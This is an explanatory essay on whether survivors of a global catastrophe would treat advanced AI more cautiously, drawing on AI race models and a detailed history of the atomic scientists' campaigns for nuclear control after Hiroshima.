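# Would the survivors of a global catastrophe be more careful about AI?

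## What is being asked, and what answers have been given?

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk, the risk of events that could kill a large part of humanity, ask whether the survivors of such an event would handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI) more carefully than people do today. One view is that people who had lived through a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic would have learned how badly things can go wrong, and would slow down. Another is that they would be frightened, poor and suspicious of their neighbours, and would build whatever they thought would protect them. No one has observed survivors in this situation, so the arguments rely on history, experiments and models, each of which resembles it only in part.

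### The terms

A catastrophe is an event, such as a nuclear war or severe pandemic, that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors able to resume technical work. In *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Nick Beckstead of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project distinguishes "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2" events, which kill everyone. Only level 1 events leave survivors, and history offers almost no examples of them. Beckstead collected estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 3 to 5 percent of the world's population and the Second World War 2 to 4 percent. The Black Death killed perhaps 17 to 45 percent, but it came centuries before modern science and industry.

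The surviving actors are the governments, armed forces, firms and scientific communities that still make decisions about AI after the catastrophe. Most survivors would not make these decisions, and a public made more cautious by the catastrophe would matter only to the extent that it influenced those who do. Advanced AI means systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), as well as superintelligence, which would far outperform people.

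Caution is the readiness to give up speed or advantage in order to lower the chance of an AI disaster. Its opposite is racing, which, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), involves a willingness to sacrifice some safety for competitive advantage. Declaring after a war that AI must never get out of hand is not enough to show caution. Leaders show it when they hold back a finished system until the tests are complete, even though a rival is close behind; when they let foreign inspectors into their data centres; when they give outside auditors access and the freedom to publish; or when they move money, chips and skilled people from making systems stronger to making them safe. Each of these steps means giving up some speed or advantage, which helps distinguish caution from an inability to build. A country whose chip factories have burned will build AI slowly whatever its leaders think of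 the danger, so its slowness is not evidence of caution.

The answer also depends heavily on how long AI development stops. If a war destroyed dozens of cities but spared enough laboratories, data centres and engineers for development to resume within a few years, the people in charge would have fresh memories of the war and probably some of the same rivals. After a collapse lasting generations, whoever built AI would know the catastrophe from books and stories, and the question would be which values, institutions and memories had survived. Evidence from scientists, governments and disaster victims who acted soon after a catastrophe applies mainly to the short interruption, while the published answers deal largely with the long one.

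### Why caution might change

A minister responsible for AI who has watched a pandemic empty her capital may no longer believe a laboratory that says its risks are under control. This is an attitude effect, in which caution changes because the same people now see danger differently. But she may fear AI more than ever and still approve a hasty project because she thinks a hostile neighbour is about to finish its own. This is a situation effect, in which rivalry, scarcity or lost trust changes the options and pressures the same people face. Or she may have died, and a general may hold her powers under emergency rule, which suspends normal legal limits on government. This is a selection effect, in which caution changes because different people or institutions now decide. Securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable, can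 contribute to both situation and selection effects.

The situation effect is easiest to see in a model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined *n* teams racing to finish the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and runs from 0 to 1. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

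Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The loss is the added chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The teams settle where gain and loss are equal:

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

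This holds as long as *μ* is smaller than *en*; above that point they take every precaution.

In an illustrative race between two teams with *μ* = 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent at an enmity of 0.5 to 75 percent at an enmity of 1. The risk rises because the teams mind losing more, not because they think disaster is less likely or less bad. Enmity is also an attitude, but toward the rival, whereas the attitude effect concerns how people see the danger. A catastrophe could also remove competitors, which lowers the risk in this version of the model. With four teams at an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75 percent, and a war that destroyed two of them while doubling the enmity between the others would leave it unchanged.

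The effect of what rivals know about each other is harder to judge. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, so a war that cut communications might help. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms under a shared hazard, in which hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft model of two competing states, includes three influences on their willingness to cut corners: their enmity, how their technical knowledge compares, and how much performance they must give up for safety. A catastrophe could change all three, and there is no reason to expect them to change together.

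People in a laboratory race behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback on winning or tying, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers expected that a higher ceiling would make people safer and that people's measured taste for risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. In an analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also pushed people toward Unsafe choices, though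 this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each person's first move.

This is modest evidence. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, the setback affected one player, not the world, and nobody in the study had lived through anything like a catastrophe. Still, it gives a reason to doubt any forecast that rests on survivors' feelings alone, because people can become more afraid of a technology and keep taking the risk when a rival is pulling ahead.

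### Adding the effects together

It helps to treat caution as a number. Give each group with a say over AI a share of power, *p*, and a caution score, *c*. Average caution is the sum, over all groups, of share times score:

*C* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃ + …

After a catastrophe both the shares and the scores may differ. The total change splits into change within groups and change in shares:

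Δ*C* = Σ *p*(before) × Δ*c* + Σ *c*(after) × Δ*p*

The selection effect is the change in each group's share of the population. Change within groups combines the effects of attitude and situation, which the arithmetic cannot separate. For example, a group that ends up one point more cautious may have become three points more cautious from fear of the technology and two points less cautious from fear of a rival.

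The numbers in this example are invented. Caution runs from 0 to 10, and three groups hold all the power.

| Group | Share before | Caution before | Share after | Caution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian regulators and scientists | 0.3 | 8 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Firms | 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Security bodies | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Average caution | | 5.5 | | 5.1 |

Every group has become more careful by one point, but the average has fallen by 0.4. Change within groups added 1.0, while the shift in power from the most cautious people to the least cautious subtracted 1.4. Someone who interviewed the survivors one by one would find each of them more cautious and could easily conclude that the world had become safer.

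The result depends on the low score of 3 given to security bodies, which is an assumption to be tested. If their caution before the catastrophe were 4, the average would be 5.7 both before and after. At any higher score, average caution would rise after the same transfer of power. The example therefore shows how much the answer depends on two matters of fact, who gains power after a catastrophe and how those people weigh the risks of AI, but it cannot show that survivors would be less careful.

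An average can also mislead if the least cautious actor determines the outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this possibility, since actors willing to abandon safety may finish first. The invented world's lowest score rose from 3 to 4, so it improved by that measure. Which measure fits depends on whether the strongest actors can restrain the rest. If anyone with enough chips can go ahead alone, the lowest score matters more, and a general rise in caution that missed a single well-equipped state would make little difference.

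### Who has answered, and why

Few writers have asked exactly this question. Most have asked whether a catastrophe would leave humanity with worse values and institutions, and treated the handling of AI as one of several consequences.

Brian Tomasik, a writer chiefly concerned with reducing suffering, gave an early answer in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). He thinks catastrophes would probably make the development of AGI more reckless, mainly because of war. War tends to speed up technological development, often through heavy public investment, and it makes countries more willing to take risks to be first and too hostile to cooperate easily. He bases this on the history of nuclear weapons, and finds international conflict behind every programme, from the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 130,000 people, to those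 of India and Pakistan. Pandemics and other disasters matter to his argument mostly because the dislocation they cause makes war more likely. He also expects governments to build AGI or at least control it, so conflict between states worries him more than competition between firms. All this is a situation effect, though he adds that people in hard or fearful conditions have less concern for the suffering of others.

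Tomasik also lists possible benefits. A damaged economy might slow technology down and leave more time for reflection, although poorer people would also have less leisure to reflect and less reason to trust one another. A common enemy can unite hostile groups, as in the Robbers Cave study of 1954, where two feuding groups of boys at a summer camp came together to solve a shared problem. One disaster may also lead people to guard against the next, as when governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another. However, Tomasik thinks the tendency of wars to cause more wars is generally stronger.

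Others are more hopeful and expect rebuilt societies to be warier of technology than the one that fell, because people who knew that an advanced civilisation had wrecked itself would be less likely to rush into the next dangerous invention. On this view the catastrophe serves as a warning event, a harm serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to leave time to respond. Beckstead had heard versions of this argument in conversation. One was that if a disaster set industry back further than science and social progress, humanity would be more mature when it came to build advanced AI. A commenter on his post, SoerenMindermann, suggested that a disaster caused by failed coordination would teach people to coordinate.

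Beckstead himself takes the opposite view. He holds that the causes of the rapid scientific and social progress of the last few centuries are poorly understood, so a shock of unprecedented size could derail it, and that today's conditions are favourable by historical standards. His main reason for concern about AI is chiefly a selection effect, since a catastrophe could change who builds it. He thinks the risk of a superintelligence with the wrong goals would rise significantly if less capable and less thoughtful scientists developed it in a violence-prone world, under the direction of an authoritarian regime. He also thinks the lessons people learn from warning events are too specific. For example, advocates of biosecurity often invoke the 1918 influenza, but it did little to alert anyone to nuclear weapons. In reply to SoerenMindermann, he made the same point about coordination, doubting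 that the failures behind devastating wars had prepared anyone to cooperate on climate change.

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) writes that global culture after such a catastrophe would be less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less open-minded about morality. He is not discussing caution about AI in that passage, but inspections and agreed delays require trust and cooperation. He also thinks a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies, and that democracy would probably not spread as widely again because its present spread was fairly lucky. He grants that a catastrophe could have a real but limited effect as a warning. He gives the example of COVID-19, after which the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic, the subject is more politicised, and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

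OscarD (2026) replied to Beckstead and MacAskill in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026. The post starts from a scenario close to the one at issue here: a country losing the race to superintelligence starts a war out of fear, the war turns nuclear, and the world's population falls below one billion. OscarD argues that both men are too confident, and that values and institutions after recovery could be better or worse than today's. The places likely to survive a nuclear winter best, such as Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, are unusually democratic. Societies with inclusive institutions tend to grow faster over the long run, so they may be the ones that rebuild the world, and memories of democracy could last through a recovery of tens or hundreds of years. OscarD also expects the survivors'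 descendants to inherit much of present morality, such as the rejection of slavery, and leans toward thinking that cooperative people would outlast ruthless ones. OscarD agrees with MacAskill about warning events, and thinks any gain in wisdom would probably be small and international relations might become more suspicious and combative than before.

Denkenberger, commenting on OscarD's post, accepted for the sake of argument that democracy and good values would eventually return, but described two ways recovery could come too late. A weakened world might be more susceptible to a global totalitarian regime that then made itself permanent. Or temporarily worse values might become permanent by shaping the values of an AGI built during that time. The second danger is greatest if AI work resumes within a few years, because a culture that needs a century to recover would have had almost no time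 to do so.

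## What did the atomic scientists do after Hiroshima, and what did they win?

The scientists who built the atomic bomb are the usual example of people who saw what a technology could do and became careful about it. After August 1945, many of them left their laboratories to campaign for civilian control of atomic energy and an international authority to oversee it. They are an imperfect stand-in for the survivors of a catastrophe, because most of them lived in a country that had won the war with its cities intact. They also feared the technology they had worked on themselves, whereas survivors of a pandemic would have to extend their fear to a different danger. But these scientists understood the danger better than anyone, had public sympathy and tried hard to slow a technology their government wanted, so their record gives some idea of how much cautious experts can achieve.

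### Warnings before the bombing

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb, because he wanted to deter Hitler from using one. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home to Britain. Intelligence officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying. He could easily refute it, but their chief still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

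The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying on the project was curiosity. People wanted to know whether the calculations would come true, and meant to join the argument about using the bomb only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat described all these groups as scientists with a social conscience and considered them a minority. Most scientists, he thought, were content to let others decide. He was writing about forty years later, so the proportions are his impression. Still, almost everyone carried on after the fear that had justified the haste was gone.

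Meanwhile, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill and urged them to talk to the Soviet Union about the bomb before the war ended, hoping to prevent an arms race. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2023) quote Churchill as saying that Bohr perhaps ought to be locked up.

The fullest warning came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima*, explain that the laboratory had finished its main tasks by then, which left some of its scientists free to think about what would follow. In June 1945 a committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck, addressed a memorandum to the government. This memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), considered how the United States might stay safe without an international agreement. Secrecy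 would not work, because Soviet scientists already understood the basic facts and could repeat the American work within a few years. Cornering the uranium supply would not work either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not help much. An attacker could hide bombs in American cities and explode them together, and a country that feared being outgunned might be tempted to do so while it could.

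They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck and colleagues recommended that the United States first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They thought that using it on Japan without warning would destroy the trust on which any agreement depended. For readers who did not believe in agreements, they added that if a race was inevitable, the country in the lead had every reason to delay its start, and a public explosion would start it at once. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a panel of four senior physicists (Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer) considered a demonstration and advised the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

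The Chicago physicist Leo Szilard then tried to reach the President directly. On 17 July, the day after the first test, he and 69 co-signers asked Truman in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms that the United States had made public in detail. The signers accepted that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to the *Szilard Petition* (1945). Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often noting when their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the lists, infers that the purpose was retaliation.

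A poll gives a better idea of what ordinary project scientists thought. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 secret ballots from the Chicago laboratory. About two thirds of the staff Daniels approached took part.

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way best brings a quick surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
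| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Only 19 of the 150 scientists wanted to rule out military use in the war. The largest group chose a "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean anything from an explosion over an empty bay to an attack on a naval base. Most wanted a warning or a pause before the full use of the bomb, which was more caution than the government showed.

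### What Hiroshima added

The scientists' arguments barely changed after the bombing. The historian Alice Kimball Smith, who had taught school at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, described their later campaign in *A peril and a hope* (1965). The scientists mainly argued that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. Franck's committee had made the same case two months before Hiroshima. Oppenheimer took his hopes for international control largely from Bohr. Smith adds in *Alice Kimball Smith's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the technical side of the project, brought the idea into official thinking during the war.

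More people were willing to campaign after Hiroshima. Seven scientists wrote the Franck Report and seventy signed the petition, but the federation that atomic scientists founded that autumn had some 3,000 members at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. Remorse was one cause. The historian Donald Strickland, cited in *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021), wrote that the atomic scientists reacted to the use of the bomb "first with elation and then with remorse". Most of them had supported the bombings at first, so the bombings seem to have changed their attitudes.

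But other things had changed too. Until August 1945, a scientist who warned the public about the bomb would have broken the law. Garisto also points to the political activism of the 1930s, years of resentment at Groves's military discipline, and the links the army had created by grouping scientists in a few laboratories. Then a bill in Congress threatened to keep atomic physics under military secrecy, which would have alarmed even physicists who felt no guilt. Nobody surveyed the same people before and after the bombing, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed. Most likely, the scientists already knew the danger, and Hiroshima made it more urgent, gave them an audience and left them free to speak.

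Oppenheimer's case shows that remorse does not always lead to action. In the autumn of 1945 he told Truman that he had blood on his hands. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) recounts that Truman afterwards told Dean Acheson, the Undersecretary of State, that he never wanted to see Oppenheimer in his office again, and that in 1946 Truman was still calling him a "cry-baby scientist". Yet Oppenheimer never said that the bomb should not have been used in the circumstances, though Smith had the impression that he later wished there had been a demonstration. In the autumn of 1945 he also accepted the bill that his younger colleagues went to Washington to defeat.

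### The fight over who would control atomic energy

On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which lawyers working with the War Department had drafted. The bill would have given a new commission sole custody of atomic materials, plants, patents and technical information, allowed military officers to hold the commission's two most powerful posts, and punished people who shared atomic information with large fines and years in prison. Groves, Bush and Conant spoke for it in the House. According to Atomic Archive, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer thought it acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee objected strongly.

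Scientists who advised the government tended to accept the bill, while those with no such role tended to fight it. Smith says that Oppenheimer felt unable to be active in the scientists' federation because he had been a government adviser since May 1945, though he advised its leaders in private. If AI researchers became more fearful after a catastrophe, those with the most access to government might face the same choice between keeping their influence and openly opposing policy.

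The House committee had planned a single day of hearings. Szilard, Edward Condon and Harold Urey, who had all worked on the bomb, protested and won another day, according to the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. By the end of October the four main project sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists, and ran it from a small office with one secretary. The Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, supported them. In December scientists in Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* under Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report.

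The scientists' campaign worked. Before the end of November Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced another, which proposed a commission of full-time civilians. The scientists kept up the pressure through the winter. In February 1946 the Federation's chairman, William Higinbotham, asked Theodore Repplier, who ran the advertising industry's public-service council, to help them reach a mass audience. Groves opposed McMahon's bill because it gave the military too small a role and put the weapons in civilian custody. Atomic Archive dates the Senate's approval to 1 June 1946 and the House's to 20 July, and Truman signed the law on 1 August.

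The law shows how much the scientists had conceded. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) made public welfare and world peace goals of atomic policy, but subject to the "paramount objective" of defence and security. A Military Liaison Committee had the right to consult with the commission on anything it considered relevant to weapons, and could take its objections to the President through the Secretaries of War and the Navy. A military officer had to head the division that developed weapons. Nobody could share even information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with another country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to report on the character, associations and loyalty of everyone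 who sought access to such data.

Hinnershitz counts relaxed rules on sharing knowledge among the scientists' gains, and the Act did direct the commission to encourage the spread of scientific information. But the scientists lost a great deal on secrecy, partly because news of a spy case in February 1946 frightened Congress. They had repeatedly told the senators that there was no secret to protect. Time's *The Congress* reported that the senators had nevertheless agreed to keep the secret and were arguing only about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

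Civilian control also did not guarantee caution, and the commission built bombs quickly. By the government's declassified count, the United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, reports that Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, was already complaining in 1948 that the commissioners were afraid to displease the armed forces and conservatives in Congress. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military had custody of nearly all the weapons from the Eisenhower years onward. The first five commissioners included Lewis Strauss, a financier and wartime naval officer, who did more than almost anyone to defeat the cautious scientists a few years later.

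### Why international control failed

The scientists considered domestic law the smaller part of the problem, since a well-run American commission could do nothing about a Soviet bomb. In early 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Acheson to develop a policy on international control. Acheson brought in a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas for what became the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

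The board thought inspection alone was weak because, if every country ran its own uranium plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to detect a secret switch to military use in factories that looked the same either way. It proposed that an international authority own and operate the dangerous activities, including uranium mining and the production of bomb material, while safe activities stayed in national and private hands. Any country that opened its own uranium mine or plant would then be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to guess its intentions. In the letter that introduces the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee praised the plan for centralising only what was essential to control, and warned that it would require the United States to disclose information that other countries did not yet have.

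Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the plan. In his speech to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, Baruch added that violators must be punished and that no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning and destroying the weapons and then discussing controls. American forces exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. In December the United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it.

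A small calculation shows why the order of steps mattered so much. Let *G* be what a country gains if both sides accept control instead of racing, and *L* what it loses if it gives up its weapons and the other side cheats. Suppose it thinks there is a chance *p* that the other side will keep its word. Going first is worthwhile only if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

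If *G* is 1 and *L* is 4, the country must be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will keep the agreement. If everyone becomes ten times more afraid of the weapon, agreement is worth ten times as much, but being cheated is also ten times as bad. *G* becomes 10, *L* becomes 40, and the threshold is still 80 percent. Fear of a technology does not by itself make it easier to give up, because people also fear the technology in a rival's hands. The calculation is crude, since fear of accidents, for example, would raise *G* and leave *L* unchanged. But it fits what happened in 1946, and a year earlier Franck's committee had similarly named lack of trust, not lack of desire for an agreement, as the only obstacle.

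More trust or a smaller loss from being cheated would have helped. Acheson and Lilienthal had tried to reduce the loss. Under their plan, a country that seized the international plants on its territory would have alerted everyone else and still needed months or longer to produce a useful number of bombs. If that had cut *L* from 4 to 1, each side would have needed to be only 50 percent sure that the other would not cheat.

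Historians disagree about how close this came to succeeding. Some blame Baruch's additions, especially the loss of the veto, which Stalin could hardly have accepted in a body where the Americans had a reliable majority. Others think the additions made little difference, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and Congress would probably have refused to share information on any terms. The second view seems stronger. If it is right, the scientists could not have solved the problem through persuasion at home, even though they had persuaded their own government to make an offer that would have been unthinkable in 1944.

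### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, some physicists wanted a crash effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which would use a fission bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen and could be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and industrialists chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. All eight members present in late October advised against the crash effort. Six of them, including Conant and Smith's husband Cyril, wrote that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever produce it. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called it evil in any light, but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

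This was the clearest act of caution by scientists in the whole period, since they were advising their country to forgo a weapon that its rival might build. But the committee also doubted that the existing design would work, and it opposed only this one type of weapon. It recommended producing more fission weapons, including small ones for the battlefield.

Three of the five commissioners agreed with their advisers. Strauss disagreed and urged Truman to go ahead. So did McMahon, the senator after whom the law on civilian control was named, who thought that a Soviet lead in hydrogen bombs would mean disaster. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told that they could, and approved the work in a meeting of about seven minutes. The possibility that a rival might get the weapon was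 enough to persuade him, and nobody at the meeting had to argue that it was safe or good. This is a clear example of the situation effect. The bomb in the first full test, in November 1952, was nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

Oppenheimer did not oppose the hydrogen bomb for long. When the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller found a workable design in 1951, he called it "technically sweet" and accepted that the work had to proceed. Smith, whose husband had voted against the weapon, said in her interview that she did not understand this. Oppenheimer's reaction recalls the curiosity that Rotblat had noticed at Los Alamos in 1944.

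Oppenheimer kept arguing against the arms race. In his 1953 essay *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he wrote that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not in any deep strategic sense offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. By then Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In December 1953 Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. The charges cited his left-wing associations before the war and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a closed hearing in April and May 1954, a three-man board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners upheld the decision four to one. Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm annulled it in December 2022, 55 years after his death, because the process had been unfair.

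The hearing was part of a wider change in who could take part in atomic policy. Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) describes how loyalty investigations and congressional attacks made open political activity dangerous for scientists from the late 1940s. Condon, who had advised McMahon's committee, was an early target. In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called him a weak link in atomic security. The Federation moved from public campaigning toward quieter work on behalf of accused colleagues. The Act that the scientists had fought to pass contained the loyalty rules. The result was a selection effect that operated without a coup or a state of emergency. Scientists who urged restraint became less likely to have the clearance they needed to take part in the decisions that mattered.

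### The scientists who drew the opposite lesson

Many scientists who had seen the same events wanted more weapons, most famously Teller. When Szilard sent him the petition in July 1945, Teller declined to circulate it at Los Alamos, replying that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. He thus treated Hiroshima as a useful warning event, then spent the following decades pressing for larger bombs. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez hurried to Washington in October 1949 to lobby for the Super, which the mathematician John von Neumann also supported.

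Some of these people had been among the cautious. The physicist Eugene Wigner signed Szilard's petition and later became a leading advocate of civil defence and missile defence. Glenn Seaborg signed the Franck Report. In October 1949, when he was abroad and missed the advisory committee's meeting, he wrote to Oppenheimer that he could not see how to recommend against the hydrogen bomb. Urey had fought the May-Johnson bill and was one of the most active speakers for international control. In January 1950 he concluded, unhappily by his own account, that the United States should build the hydrogen bomb. His opinion of nuclear war had not changed, but he had given up hope of an agreement.

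In the first years after the war, the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of the bomb. Once both sides had the bomb, he became Britain's most famous opponent of nuclear weapons.

These cases challenge the idea that a shock makes experts cautious. The scientists were equally well informed, and most were equally frightened, but they disagreed about whether the weapon or the enemy was the greater danger. Personal history often shaped their view of the enemy. Teller and Wigner, for example, came from Hungary, which had fallen under Soviet rule. In the terms of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the bomb made everyone more afraid of disaster, while the events of 1948 to 1950 raised enmity, and for many scientists enmity rose more than fear of disaster.

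### Pugwash

The movement's next phase followed a more specific warning, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The test spread far more fallout than the bomb's designers expected and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Rotblat, who had by then turned to medical physics, worked out from the published data that the bomb must have been much dirtier than officials had admitted. Russell drafted a statement for scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and Albert Einstein signed it days before his death. Russell released the statement, which became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, in London on 9 July 1955 with eleven signatures. The signers appealed to governments to recognise that a world war could no longer serve their purposes, and called for scientists to meet and assess the danger.

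The first meeting took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Twenty-two people came, including seven Americans and three from the Soviet Union. They discussed radiation, arms control and the responsibility of scientists, and largely agreed on the technical questions. More conferences followed, usually at least once a year.

The method depended on privacy. Participants spoke as individuals in closed sessions, so they could try out an idea without committing a government to it. If the other side liked the idea, they could recommend it at home. The participants also shared a way of arguing, so a Soviet physicist could check an American's claim about seismic waves for himself, whatever he thought of American motives. In the earlier calculation, this kind of contact affects *p*, the confidence that the other side will keep its word, and *L*,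 because scientists could design ways to detect cheating before it did much harm.

The participants' influence then depended on whom they knew. The Americans at the Moscow conference in late 1960 included Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who took senior posts under President Kennedy a few weeks later. The Soviet Academy of Sciences chose the Soviet participants with the Communist Party's approval, which limited their independence but also meant their reports could reach high officials. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that few outsiders could reach Soviet leaders, but a leader who accepted a scientist's idea could put it into effect quickly. American scientists had far easier access to government but much more trouble getting a policy past Congress, the armed forces and the weapons laboratories.

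### Did it change any treaties?

The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* acknowledges that scientists' early efforts to influence the American government failed. It lists limits on nuclear testing and on missile defence as their two main later successes.

Pugwash played a part in the talks on nuclear testing. Governments could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but they could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet government suspected the inspectors would be spies. At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", as a partial substitute. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December and also offered two or three inspections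 a year. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the talks on a complete ban failed.

The treaty that the two countries signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where no inspections were necessary. The scientists' best idea had solved the problem of inspections, which the treaty avoided by leaving out underground tests, and the powers continued those tests for decades. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, gives more credit in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) to public anger about fallout, which made atmospheric testing politically damaging. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders. Pugwash was not useless, since its members had kept a technical conversation going for six years, but a government that wanted to stop fallout without inspections could have reached the same treaty without Pugwash.

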